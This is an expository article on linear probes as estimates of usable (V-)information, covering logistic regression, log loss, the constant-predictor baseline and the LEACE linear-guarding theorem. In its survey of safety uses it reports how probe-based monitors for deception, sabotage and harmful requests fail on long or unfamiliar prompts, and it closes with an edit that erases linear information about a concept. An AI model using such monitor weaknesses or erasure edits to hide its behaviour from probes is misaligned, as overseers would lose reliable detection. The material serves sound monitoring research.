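# Linear probes as estimates of usable information, and how they depend on the data distribution

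## What a linear probe is and what its scores mean

A linear probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. The property might be a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement, or whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe predicts the property well on inputs it was not trained on, the network's internal numbers contain information about that property that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers first used probes to study what networks represent, and AI companies now also use them to monitor deployed language models because they need little computation.

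A probe is easy to train, but its score is harder to interpret because it depends on more than the network being probed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, treats the score as a function of four things: the probe, the network, the data used to train the network, and the labelled data used to train and test the probe.

### Hidden states and labels

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token position, called a hidden state or, in many papers, an activation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probed the open model Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each hidden state. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 8,000 hidden states,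 which contain about 65 million numbers in total.

A basic probe reads one vector per example, so the experimenter has to choose a layer and a way to get one vector from many tokens. Experimenters often choose the layer by trial and error. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, scoring on the rest, and rotating the parts. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested more directly which hidden states mattered. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, swapped in single hidden states from an otherwise identical prompt about Toronto, and recorded which swaps pushed the model towards calling the statement true. One influential group of hidden states was at the end of the statement and its closing punctuation mark. They took their hidden states from that punctuation mark, at layer 15.

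When the property belongs to a whole conversation, the experimenter needs a pooling rule that turns many tokens into one score. The common rules use the last token, the average over all tokens, or the highest-scoring token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes attention pooling, in which training sets how much weight each token gets. If the score is linear and the pooling rule is a plain average, scoring the average of the hidden states gives the same number as averaging the scores of the individual tokens.

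The choice of pooling rule can change a probe's score substantially. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares pooling rules across 20 domains, using a probe whose direction is the difference between the two class averages. On AUROC, a ranking score for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the last token gave a mean of 0.952 and the average over all tokens gave 0.853. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite on their own task, where last-token probes did consistently badly and averaging did well, probably because whether a conversation is "high-stakes" depends on all of it. So no pooling rule is correct in general, and a probe's score depends on the pooling rule as well as the layer.

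A probe also needs a dataset of examples, each with a concept label, which is the property the probe must predict. Marks and Tegmark built theirs from templates. They filled in a sentence frame about cities and countries, correctly for some rows and incorrectly for others, and labelled each row true or false. Labelling properties of behaviour takes more work. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), each row is a query together with the model's reply, and the label records whether the reply is a lie. A reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. The probe is given the query and the reply but not the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

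Surface features can also reveal the label. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the first attempts relied on particular words. They therefore generated situations first and then messages, and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort using words such as "trivial". They also removed ambiguous cases and balanced their evaluation sets so that half the examples were high-stakes. The probe's score depends on the data, which each of these choices changed.

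### Logistic regression, step by step

Write the hidden state as $h = (h_1, \dots, h_d)$. The probe has one weight $w_i$ for each entry and a single extra number $b$, the bias. It first computes a weighted sum,

$$z = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_d h_d + b,$$

and then squeezes that sum into a probability between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function,

$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) works through an example that uses six hand-made features of a film review in place of a hidden state. The review contains three positive words (weight 2.5 each) and two negative ones (weight −5 each), and there are four other features. The weighted sum $z$ is 0.833, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.70 that the review is favourable. $z$ is the natural logarithm of the odds, which here are about 2.3 to 1. The usual rule is to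 answer "yes" when $z$ is positive, which means the probability is above one half.

With more than two classes, the probe computes one weighted sum per class and uses the softmax function instead of the sigmoid. Softmax exponentiates each sum and divides the result by the total of all the exponentials, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Alain and Bengio (2016) used softmax probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*.

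Training means choosing the weights and the bias. The standard criterion is the log loss, also called cross-entropy. For $N$ examples, where $p_i$ is the probability the probe gave to the correct label of example $i$,

$$\text{log loss} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_i .$$

If the film review is favourable, the probability of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.51 bits. If it is unfavourable, the probe gave the correct label a probability of only 0.30, and the loss is 1.74 bits. Confident mistakes give much larger losses, such as 6.6 bits when the correct label gets a probability of 0.01. Most software uses natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts the result to bits. The training problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best solution.

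A good fit to the training examples proves little, though. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 weights. If there are fewer training examples than weights, some weighted sum will almost always classify them all correctly, even if the labels are random. The loss then keeps falling as the weights grow and push the predicted probabilities toward 0 and 1. There are two standard precautions against this.

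The first is a penalty on large weights. The most common version, L2, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a widely used implementation, applies it by default, and raising the setting C weakens it. Because the penalty acts on the weights, its effect depends on the scale of the inputs. An entry that varies over a tiny range needs a large weight, and so incurs a large penalty, to have much effect. *AgentDecept* (2026), which probes AI agents for deceptive behaviour, therefore standardises every entry to a common scale before fitting. *Telling FIBS* (2026), on detecting sabotage, divides the hidden states at each layer by their typical length.

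The second precaution is to score the probe on held-out examples that are properly separate from those used to fit it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models many questions about each image and kept all questions about one image in the same part of an 80/10/10 split. Otherwise a probe could do well on held-out questions by recognising images it was fitted on.

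### Entropy and mutual information

A bit is the information in one flip of a fair coin. More generally, the entropy of an uncertain outcome is

$$H = \sum_a p(a) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(a)},$$

which is the lowest average log loss anyone can achieve when predicting it from the probabilities alone. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, since a forecaster who states 90 percent every time is seldom surprised.

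Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose someone flips a fair coin out of sight and a witness reports the result, correctly 90 percent of the time. The uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit before the report and 0.47 bits after it, the same as for a coin weighted 90/10. The mutual information between the report and the coin is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

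For a probe, the concept label corresponds to the coin and the hidden state to the report. Mutual information measures what a reader could extract by using any pattern, however complex, but a linear probe can only take weighted sums. The information a restricted reader can extract is called usable information, or V-information, and it never exceeds the mutual information.

### Accuracy, AUROC and log loss

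The three most common scores in the literature are accuracy, AUROC and log loss. Accuracy is the share of examples the probe labels correctly at some threshold, usually a predicted probability of 0.5. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Log loss is the loss minimized in training, computed on held-out data.

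The witness example shows how they differ. Three forecasters hear the same reports and always side with the witness, but state different levels of confidence.

| Stated probability that the witness is right | Accuracy | AUROC | Log loss (bits) | Bits saved against always stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 0.90 | 1.33 | −0.33 |

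The three forecasters have the same accuracy and AUROC but different log loss. The first uses all the information the witness provides, the second loses some of it through overconfidence, and the third would get a lower log loss by ignoring the witness and stating 0.5 every time.

Accuracy does not measure confidence, and it is easy to misread when one label is rare. If 1 percent of replies are lies, a classifier that always answers "honest" is 99 percent accurate. AUROC avoids this problem because it does not depend on the share of positives. However, it depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration (whether events given a probability of 80 percent happen 80 percent of the time). It also averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 for their probes across test datasets. But at a threshold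 that flagged 1 percent of low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught only 43 percent of the high-stakes ones, and its probabilities were imperfectly calibrated.

Log loss reflects both ranking and calibration, but not how much worse some mistakes are than others in practice. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack when they set their thresholds, because attacks are rare and false alarms annoy many users. That kind of weighted error rate is arguably the right thing to report for a monitor, but it can't be used to measure information. Only log loss converts directly into bits, by subtraction, as in the last column of the table. An accuracy of 90 percent or an AUROC of 0.90 can't be converted without further assumptions. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021),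 in *Conditional probing*, used log loss to report their results as bits of information about a word's part of speech and several other properties.

### Where probes came from

Neuroscientists decoded properties from internal activity before researchers did so with language models, as John Hewitt notes in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*. Belinkov traces the method's use in language processing to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation system.

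Alain and Bengio supplied the term "probe" and the linear form in the same year, working on image networks. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine, which measure without disturbing it. On ResNet-50, a 2015-era network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw pixels got 99 percent of held-out images wrong. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31 percent at the last block. Later layers cannot add information about the photograph, because they compute everything from earlier ones. Whether a picture contains a lion, for example, is at most one bit of information, and the pixels already hold it. Their explanation for the falling error was that the layers rearrange information into a form that a linear classifier can use. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the first layers of an untrained network with random weights still cut the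 probe's error from 8 to 2 percent, so a good score did not have to mean that the network had learned anything.

Linguists and computer scientists then probed sentence representations for tense, syntax and much else. Many chose linear probes, reasoning that a network's final layer is itself linear and so needs its information in linear form. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) attributes this reasoning to Alain and Bengio. By 2023, attention had moved to whether language models internally distinguish true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark found clear linear structure, but also described failures of earlier truth probes, some of which did not work on statements containing the word "not".

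Most current work on linear probes is about safety. *AgentDecept* fits logistic regression at layer 27 of an open model and uses the highest-scoring token to decide whether to flag an agent's whole run. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares more complex lie detectors with a plain logistic regression baseline. Google, drawing on work by Kramár and colleagues, has deployed probes on user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

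A probe's score is hard to interpret without knowing what to compare it with and which data it was measured on. Belinkov gives the example of a probing experiment that returns a score of 87.8, and asks whether that is high or low, and compared with what. The same probe can also score very differently on different data. The mean-pooled linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 13.7 percent of attacks in short prompts and 99.1 percent of attacks in very long ones. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful requests scored between 98.8 and 100 percent on data like their training data, but between 7.5 and 34.2 percent on two other collections of harmful prompts.

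## Usable information: what a restricted reader can extract

A linear probe can only take weighted sums, so its score reflects that limit as well as the network. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu, Zhao and colleagues made the reader's limits part of the definition of information. Their motivating example is encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to anyone else. Xu and colleagues designed a measure that differs between these two readers, called predictive V-information, where V is the set of prediction methods available to the reader.

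### The definition

Let $X$ be what the reader sees and $Y$ what the reader has to predict. For a probe, $X$ is the hidden state and $Y$ is the concept label. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the empty input when the reader must predict $Y$ without seeing $X$. A predictor $f$ takes either a value $x$ or $\varnothing$ and outputs a probability for every possible label. Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that $f$ gives to label $y$ after seeing $x$.

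The predictor family $V$ is a set of such predictors. For a linear probe it has one member for every setting of the weights and the bias. Xu and colleagues impose one condition on the family, which they call optional ignorance:

$$\text{for every } f \in V \text{ and every } P \text{ that } f \text{ can output, some } f' \in V \text{ has } f'[x] = f'[\varnothing] = P \text{ for all } x.$$

In words, if the reader can ever state a certain set of probabilities, the reader can also state them every time, whatever the input.

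Logistic regression meets this condition. Suppose a probe outputs 0.7 for some hidden state. Setting all the weights to zero and the bias to about 0.85 makes the output $p = \sigma(b) = 0.7$ for every hidden state. To handle the empty input, Hewitt and colleagues feed the probe a constant in place of the hidden state, such as a vector of zeros, and with zero weights the output is still $\sigma(b)$. According to *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021), most neural networks also meet the condition, provided that training can change all of their parameters.

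Next come two entropies, one with the input and one without:

$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big], \qquad H_V(Y) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the distribution the examples come from. Each V-entropy is therefore the lowest average log loss the family can reach on that distribution, first with the hidden state and then without it. The formulas use an infimum (inf), the greatest lower bound, because sometimes no predictor attains a lowest value. For example, if a weighted sum separates the two classes perfectly, the loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it.

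V-information is the difference between the two:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

In the earlier example of the witness who is right about a coin flip 90 percent of the time, let $x$ be 1 if the witness reports heads and −1 if the witness reports tails. A logistic regression with a weight of 2.2 and no bias extracts all 0.53 bits of the mutual information. Because $x$ has only two values, a logistic regression can output any probability for each, so it isn't really restricted.

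### Properties

Optional ignorance ensures that V-information is never negative. Under this condition, the family always contains a predictor that ignores the hidden state and does as well as the best prediction made without it, so the best predictor in the family can't do worse.

Without this requirement, usable information could be negative. Suppose 90 percent of labels are positive and the input is an unrelated fair coin flip, coded as 1 or −1. Without the input, the reader can predict a probability of 0.9 every time, for a loss of 0.47 bits. With the input, suppose the reader must use a logistic regression with no bias. Its best weight is zero, which gives a probability of 0.5 every time and a loss of 1 bit. The usable information would then be −0.53 bits, when it should be zero for an unrelated input.

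The guarantee applies to the best predictor in the family on the true distribution. A probe trained on a limited sample can do worse than a constant prediction. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error that is tighter for simpler families.

If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, V-information is zero, because the label has the same distribution at every value of $x$ and the same prediction is therefore best everywhere. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that accuracy has no such fixed baseline. Always guessing the most common label gives an accuracy equal to that label's share of the data, which varies between datasets.

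Enlarging the family never raises either V-entropy, since the infimum is then over a larger set. But their difference, the V-information, can fall if the larger family predicts much better without the input and only slightly better with it. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this can't happen if both families can match the overall label frequencies. Logistic regression can match them with its bias alone, so any larger family extracts at least as much information.

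When $V$ contains every possible predictor, V-information is Shannon's mutual information. The proof rests on a decomposition of the log loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big] = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid X)\,\|\,f[X]\big)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains for an unrestricted reader. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the predicted ones, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. An unrestricted reader can predict the true probabilities and bring the second term to zero, but a restricted reader may be unable to, which leaves the second term positive.

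Another special case is linear regression. Let the label be a number, and let each predictor output a bell curve with a fixed variance of ½, centred on a linear function of $x$. The log loss in natural units (nats) is then the squared error plus a constant, and V-information works out as

$$I_V(X \to Y) = R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(Y),$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variance that the regression explains. So a familiar statistic turns out to be V-information for one particular family, up to a scale factor.

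The scale factor makes V-information depend on the units of $Y$. Suppose $Y$ is a person's height, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and $R^2$ is 0.5. V-information is 0.005 nats if the heights are in metres and 50 nats if they are in centimetres. If height and the predictor are jointly Gaussian, the mutual information is 0.35 nats in either unit. V-information can therefore exceed mutual information for some families, in this case because the fixed variance fits the labels badly. A logistic probe's usable information is at most the mutual information, because its bias can match the label frequencies, which makes its V-entropy without the input equal to the ordinary entropy.

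V-information also differs from mutual information in that it isn't symmetric. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with one-way functions, which are easy to compute but assumed in modern cryptography to be infeasible to invert. A reader limited to efficient algorithms can compute the output from the input but can't recover the input from the output.

Linear probes show the same asymmetry on a much smaller scale. Let $x$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $y$ be its absolute value. The mutual information is 0.92 bits. A linear probe that predicts $y$ from $x$ extracts none of it, because $y$ is 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle, so neither a positive nor a negative weight helps. In the other direction, a linear softmax probe can predict $x$ from $y$ well enough to extract all 0.92 bits. The phrase "the usable information between the hidden state and the label" is therefore ambiguous,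 and the arrow in $I_V(X \to Y)$ specifies the direction.

### How computation creates usable information

The data processing inequality is a basic theorem of Shannon's theory. For any function $t$,

$$I(t(X); Y) \le I(X; Y).$$

Processing an input $X$ into $t(X)$ can lose information about $Y$ but can't add any, because mutual information measures what an ideal reader could extract from $X$. If computing $t(X)$ helped predict $Y$, the ideal reader would already compute it.

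V-information doesn't obey this inequality. In the example that Xu and colleagues use, $X$ is a text encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher, and $t$ is the decryption algorithm. With unlimited computation, the reader could get either text from the other, so both have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic of the message. But if $V$ is a class of ordinary language-processing models, then

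$$I_V(t(X) \to Y) > I_V(X \to Y) \approx 0.$$

Decryption adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it turns text that these models can't use into text they can. Training a network to produce good hidden states is similar. Alain and Bengio had made the point earlier with two pictures, a photograph and a hex dump (a file's raw bytes printed as digits and letters). They wrote in the caption that the hex dump contains more information, though people can only see what is in the photograph.

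Xu and colleagues also compared V-information with mutual information on video data. They tried to recover the order of frames in 20-frame videos of drifting handwritten digits from how well each frame predicts the others. In one version the digits moved deterministically, so mutual information was the same for every pair of frames and could not be used to order them. V-information, with an image-prediction network as the family, still recovered the order for frames fewer than nine steps apart.

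Xu and colleagues write that V-information violates the data processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, reply that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement seems to be about wording. Both groups accept the inequality as a theorem about mutual information, and V-information is a different quantity that the theorem doesn't cover.

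Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, extend the idea beyond predicting a chosen label. Like Xu and colleagues, they limit the observer's computation. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that such an observer can learn from a dataset, with no particular task in mind. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which learned superhuman play from the rules of a game, without any human games to study. Classical information theory suggests that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training algorithm are short. Finzi and colleagues consider that conclusion absurd, and limiting the observer's computation avoids it.

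### An exclusive-or example

We can compute the gap between mutual information and linear usable information exactly in a small example. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label be their product, $y = x_1 x_2$. This is exclusive-or in another notation, since $y$ is −1 exactly when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y = x_1 x_2$ | Linear score $z$ |
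|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $b + w_1 + w_2$ |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | $b - w_1 - w_2$ |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | $b + w_1 - w_2$ |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | $b - w_1 + w_2$ |

The label is a fair coin flip, so its entropy is 1 bit. Anyone who sees both signs can work out the label with certainty, so the mutual information between the signs and the label is also 1 bit.

A linear probe can extract none of it. The weights cancel when the scores are averaged over the two rows where $y$ is 1, and also over the two rows where $y$ is −1, so the average score is $b$ in both cases. The log loss is a convex function of the score, so spreading the scores around their average can only raise the average loss. The best weights are therefore both zero, and the best bias is then zero too. The probe gives a probability of 0.5 every time, at a loss of 1 bit. A constant predictor does equally well, so the linear usable information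 is 0.

If we add the product $x_3 = x_1 x_2$ as a third feature, a probe with a weight of 5 on $x_3$ and zero on the others has a loss of 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring the loss as close to zero as desired. The linear usable information is now 1 bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit, since $x_1$ and $x_2$ already determine $x_3$.

A neural network can compute this feature with one small layer. The product equals $|x_1 + x_2| - 1$, and two rectified linear units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) can compute the absolute value. The layer can thus raise the linear usable information from zero to its maximum.

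Accuracy can be misleading in this example. The score $z = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ has the right sign in three of the four rows, so a linear classifier can be 75 percent accurate on a balanced label even though the linear usable information is zero. AUROC is 0.5 for every choice of weights. A reader could get 0.31 bits by thresholding the score and then estimating the label probabilities on each side of the threshold, but thresholding is nonlinear, so this reader is outside the family of logistic regressions. Usable information is defined for a particular family of probability forecasts, and requiring a straight decision boundary is not enough to specify that family.

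### What should a probe estimate?

Researchers disagreed about whether to restrict the probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that the natural aim of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the hidden state and the property. A probe's log loss is the true conditional entropy plus a non-negative mismatch term, so the label's entropy minus that loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. On this view, researchers should use the probe with the lowest loss, however complex it is, because it gives the tightest bound.

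This went against common practice. Many researchers preferred simple probes because they worried that a powerful one might learn the task by itself and so reveal little about the network. Pimentel and colleagues called the distinction between a probe learning the task and the hidden states encoding the property a false dichotomy, because the two don't differ in terms of mutual information.

Their position has some advantages. Mutual information depends only on the hidden states and the labels, so researchers don't have to justify a choice of probe family. Simplicity is also hard to define. Counting layers isn't enough, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function if the layer is wide enough. Finally, results from a weak probe can be misleading. If a linear probe finds a property in one layer but not in another, the property may be present in both and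 just easier to extract from the first. In the exclusive-or example, a researcher who used only a linear probe on $x_1$ and $x_2$ might report that they contain no information about $y$, even though they determine it completely.

But Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that perfect probes would teach researchers about language and nothing about BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT almost certainly gives different hidden states to different sentences, so a reader could in principle recover the sentence from the hidden states. By the data processing inequality, the hidden states then contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does, so the answer to the probing question is known before the experiment starts.

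Pimentel and colleagues' experiments showed how far real probes are from that ideal. They trained 50 neural probes for each estimate and kept the best, comparing BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the estimated uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without either vector, 0.39 bits given fastText's and 0.23 bits given BERT's. BERT's vector left less uncertainty than fastText's in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish it left 0.13 bits more, which is impossible for the true quantities, because BERT's vector determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the right functions from finite data. They ended by urging the field to study ease of extraction, and in a footnote they named Xu and colleagues as possibly the only ones who had tried to formalise it.

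Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem but draw the opposite conclusion, that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing." They ask readers to imagine a system that gives every sentence its own unique integer. The integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence, yet nobody would say the system had analysed the sentence. Because mutual information can't distinguish the two, it misses what probing is meant to study, which is the useful work the network has done on its input.

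In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt gives a fuller version with boxes that receive hard logic puzzles. The task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long formula. One box prints a solution when there is one, but in a code of two invented words, with a hidden coin flip deciding which word means true. Another box prints a unique serial number for each puzzle. The two outputs have the same mutual information with whether the puzzle has a solution. But any realistic reader only has to decode the first output, whereas given the serial number they would still have to solve the puzzle. A probe is like the simple decoder that translates the invented words.

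On this view, the family is a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. Logistic regression, for example, tests whether the property is available as a weighted sum. Another family tests an earlier proposal that, after a linear transformation, the squared distances between words' hidden states match the distances between those words in the sentence's syntax tree. A good score under such a narrow family would be surprising, and therefore informative, whereas one under a family that can represent anything mostly confirms that the sentence contained the information.

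The weakness of this position is that the researcher has to pick the family. Hewitt and colleagues say the choice should rest on reasons from outside the theory, and they decline to name a correct one. V-information requires researchers to state the restriction but gives no way to choose it, so the complaint that "simple" is undefined still has some force. Oddly, a network also seems to gain knowledge whenever somebody invents a better decoder. Hewitt prefers to say that the information was extractable all along, and that any probe gives only a lower bound on what a network knows.

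The two sides have since moved closer. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) concede that the 2020 analysis covered only the limit of unlimited data, where there would be no reason to use a pretrained network. They propose measuring what a learner can extract after a given number of labelled examples. This quantity can be negative, and processing can increase it. As the number of examples grows, it converges to the mutual information if the learner's family includes the true distribution, and to V-information if it doesn't. A year later, in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel and colleagues wrote that "the measure we are interested in is a V-information." That left open which family to use, and in particular whether it should match what the network's own components can extract.

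The data processing inequality is still useful for probing because it limits how well any probe can score. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses the best possible prediction from the full input as the ceiling. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies whose true effects varied by an unknown amount, then probed the networks for the total precision of the evidence. The largest network's probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.64, which should be compared with the 0.82 that the inputs allowed rather than with 1.

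The right family depends on the purpose. Anyone who needs to be sure that a representation does not reveal a person's race or gender should use the strongest reader available, as Pimentel and colleagues recommend. Xu and colleagues tested methods that train a representation to hide such an attribute from one class of neural networks. On three standard datasets, the methods generally worked against that class, but other classes could still extract the attribute. For someone planning to deploy a linear monitor, linear usable information is the relevant quantity, since the monitor can't use information that only a stronger reader could extract.

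## The constant predictor as the zero point

A probe's gain in bits is the log loss of the best constant predictor, which assigns the same label probabilities to every example, minus the probe's own log loss. The constant predictor's loss depends only on how common each label is. It is also the most a probe can gain, since log loss can't fall below zero.

### Label frequencies and label entropy

Suppose label $a$ makes up a share $\pi_a$ of the examples, and a constant predictor always gives it the probability $q_a$. The predictor's log loss exceeds the label entropy $H$ by

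$$-\sum_a \pi_a \log_2 q_a - H = \sum_a \pi_a \log_2 \frac{\pi_a}{q_a},$$

which is the KL divergence between the label frequencies and the stated probabilities. To see that it can't be negative, take the fact that $\ln t \le t - 1$ for any positive $t$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Setting $t = q_a / \pi_a$ and averaging over the labels gives

$$\sum_a \pi_a \ln \frac{q_a}{\pi_a} \le \sum_a (q_a - \pi_a) = 0,$$

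because the frequencies and the stated probabilities each add up to 1. The excess loss is therefore zero when every $q_a$ equals $\pi_a$ and positive otherwise. So the best constant predictor outputs the label frequencies, and its log loss is the label entropy.

With 50/50 labels, the best constant predictor has a loss of 1 bit, and a perfect probe would gain that whole bit. With 95/5 labels, the loss is

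$$0.95 \times 0.074 + 0.05 \times 4.32 = 0.286 \text{ bits},$$

so even a perfect probe can gain only 0.286 bits. A probe with a log loss of 0.25 bits has extracted 0.75 bits from the balanced dataset, but only 0.036 bits from the unbalanced one.

On the 95/5 data, always predicting the majority label is 95 percent accurate. The best constant predictor assigns that label a probability of 0.95, so its accuracy is the same. If it assigned a probability of 1 instead, its loss would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to the correct label in 5 percent of cases.

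The witness who is right 90 percent of the time provides 0.53 bits about a fair coin, but only 0.115 bits if the coin lands heads 95 percent of the time. The witness's report also no longer improves the best guess. Even after a report of tails, heads has a probability of 0.68, so the best guess is always heads and its accuracy stays at 95 percent. Similarly, a probe on rare labels can extract information without being more accurate than always guessing the majority label.

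Dividing the bits gained by the label entropy gives the share of the available information that a probe extracts. scikit-learn's *d2_log_loss_score* computes this ratio. It is 1 for a perfect predictor, 0 for a model that always predicts the class proportions of the labels under evaluation, and negative for a model with a higher log loss than that. A predictor that always assigns probability 0.5 to each class scores 0 on balanced labels and −2.5 on 95/5 labels. The ratio makes datasets with different label frequencies easier to compare, but it still depends on those frequencies. For example, the witness provides 53 percent of the available information about the fair coin and 40 percent about the biased one.

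### When a linear probe gains nothing

A probe has zero usable information when the best linear predictor does no better than the constant. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this happens under a simple condition on the hidden states. Assume that every class occurs and that the hidden states have a finite mean. Then these statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor beats the best constant predictor, under any non-negative loss that is convex in the predictor's scores.
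- Every class has the same mean hidden state.
- Every entry of the hidden state has zero covariance with every class label, coded as 1 for members of the class and 0 for everything else.

Belrose and colleagues say that such hidden states "linearly guard" the label. The theorem covers the log loss and other convex losses, such as those used in least-squares regression and support vector machines.

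**Equal means imply no gain.** Take any linear score $z = b + w \cdot h$ and any convex loss $\ell(z, y)$. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Apply it within each class $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z, y) \mid y\big] \ge \ell\big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid y],\, y\big) = \ell(b + w \cdot \mu,\, y).$$

The equality holds because the score is linear and every class has the same mean hidden state $\mu$. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs the score $b + w \cdot \mu$ for every example. Averaging over the classes shows that the linear predictor does no better than this constant one, and so no better than the best constant. The argument also covers the exclusive-or example, where both classes had a mean of zero.

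**No gain implies equal means.** For this direction the log loss is enough. Take a binary label $y$, coded 1 or 0, with a share $\pi$ of ones. In natural units, the slope of the average log loss with respect to the weight $w_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p - y)\, h_i\big],$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of $y = 1$. The best constant predictor has zero weights and $p = \pi$ for every example, and there the slope becomes

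$$\pi\, \mathbb{E}[h_i] - \mathbb{E}[y h_i] = -\mathrm{Cov}(h_i, y) = -\pi (1 - \pi)\big(\mathbb{E}[h_i \mid y = 1] - \mathbb{E}[h_i \mid y = 0]\big).$$

If the covariance between $h_i$ and the label were not zero, a small weight on $h_i$ with the right sign would lower the loss, and the constant predictor would not be the best. So if the constant predictor is the best, every such covariance is zero and the two class means are equal. Belrose and colleagues give the same argument for any number of classes.

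The zero point is the same for every convex loss, because the first half of the proof covers all of them and the second half needs only the log loss. If logistic regression gains nothing from a set of hidden states, a support vector machine can't improve on a constant score under its own loss either. When the gain is above zero, its size depends on the loss.

We can also estimate the gain when the class means are close together. Suppose the hidden state is a single number and the class means are $d$ standard deviations apart. Expanding the log loss to second order around the constant predictor gives a gain of about $\pi(1-\pi)d^2/2$ nats, which is about 0.007 bits for balanced classes and $d = 0.2$.

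### An edit that sets linear usable information to zero

By the theorem, editing the hidden states so that the class means coincide removes all linear usable information about a concept. For an edit of the form $r(h) = Ph + c$, where $P$ is a matrix and $c$ a fixed vector, the covariance between the edited hidden state and the label is $P$ times the original covariance. The edit therefore removes this information exactly when $P$ maps the original covariance to zero. For a binary label, this means that $P$ must map the difference between the two class means, $\delta$, to zero.

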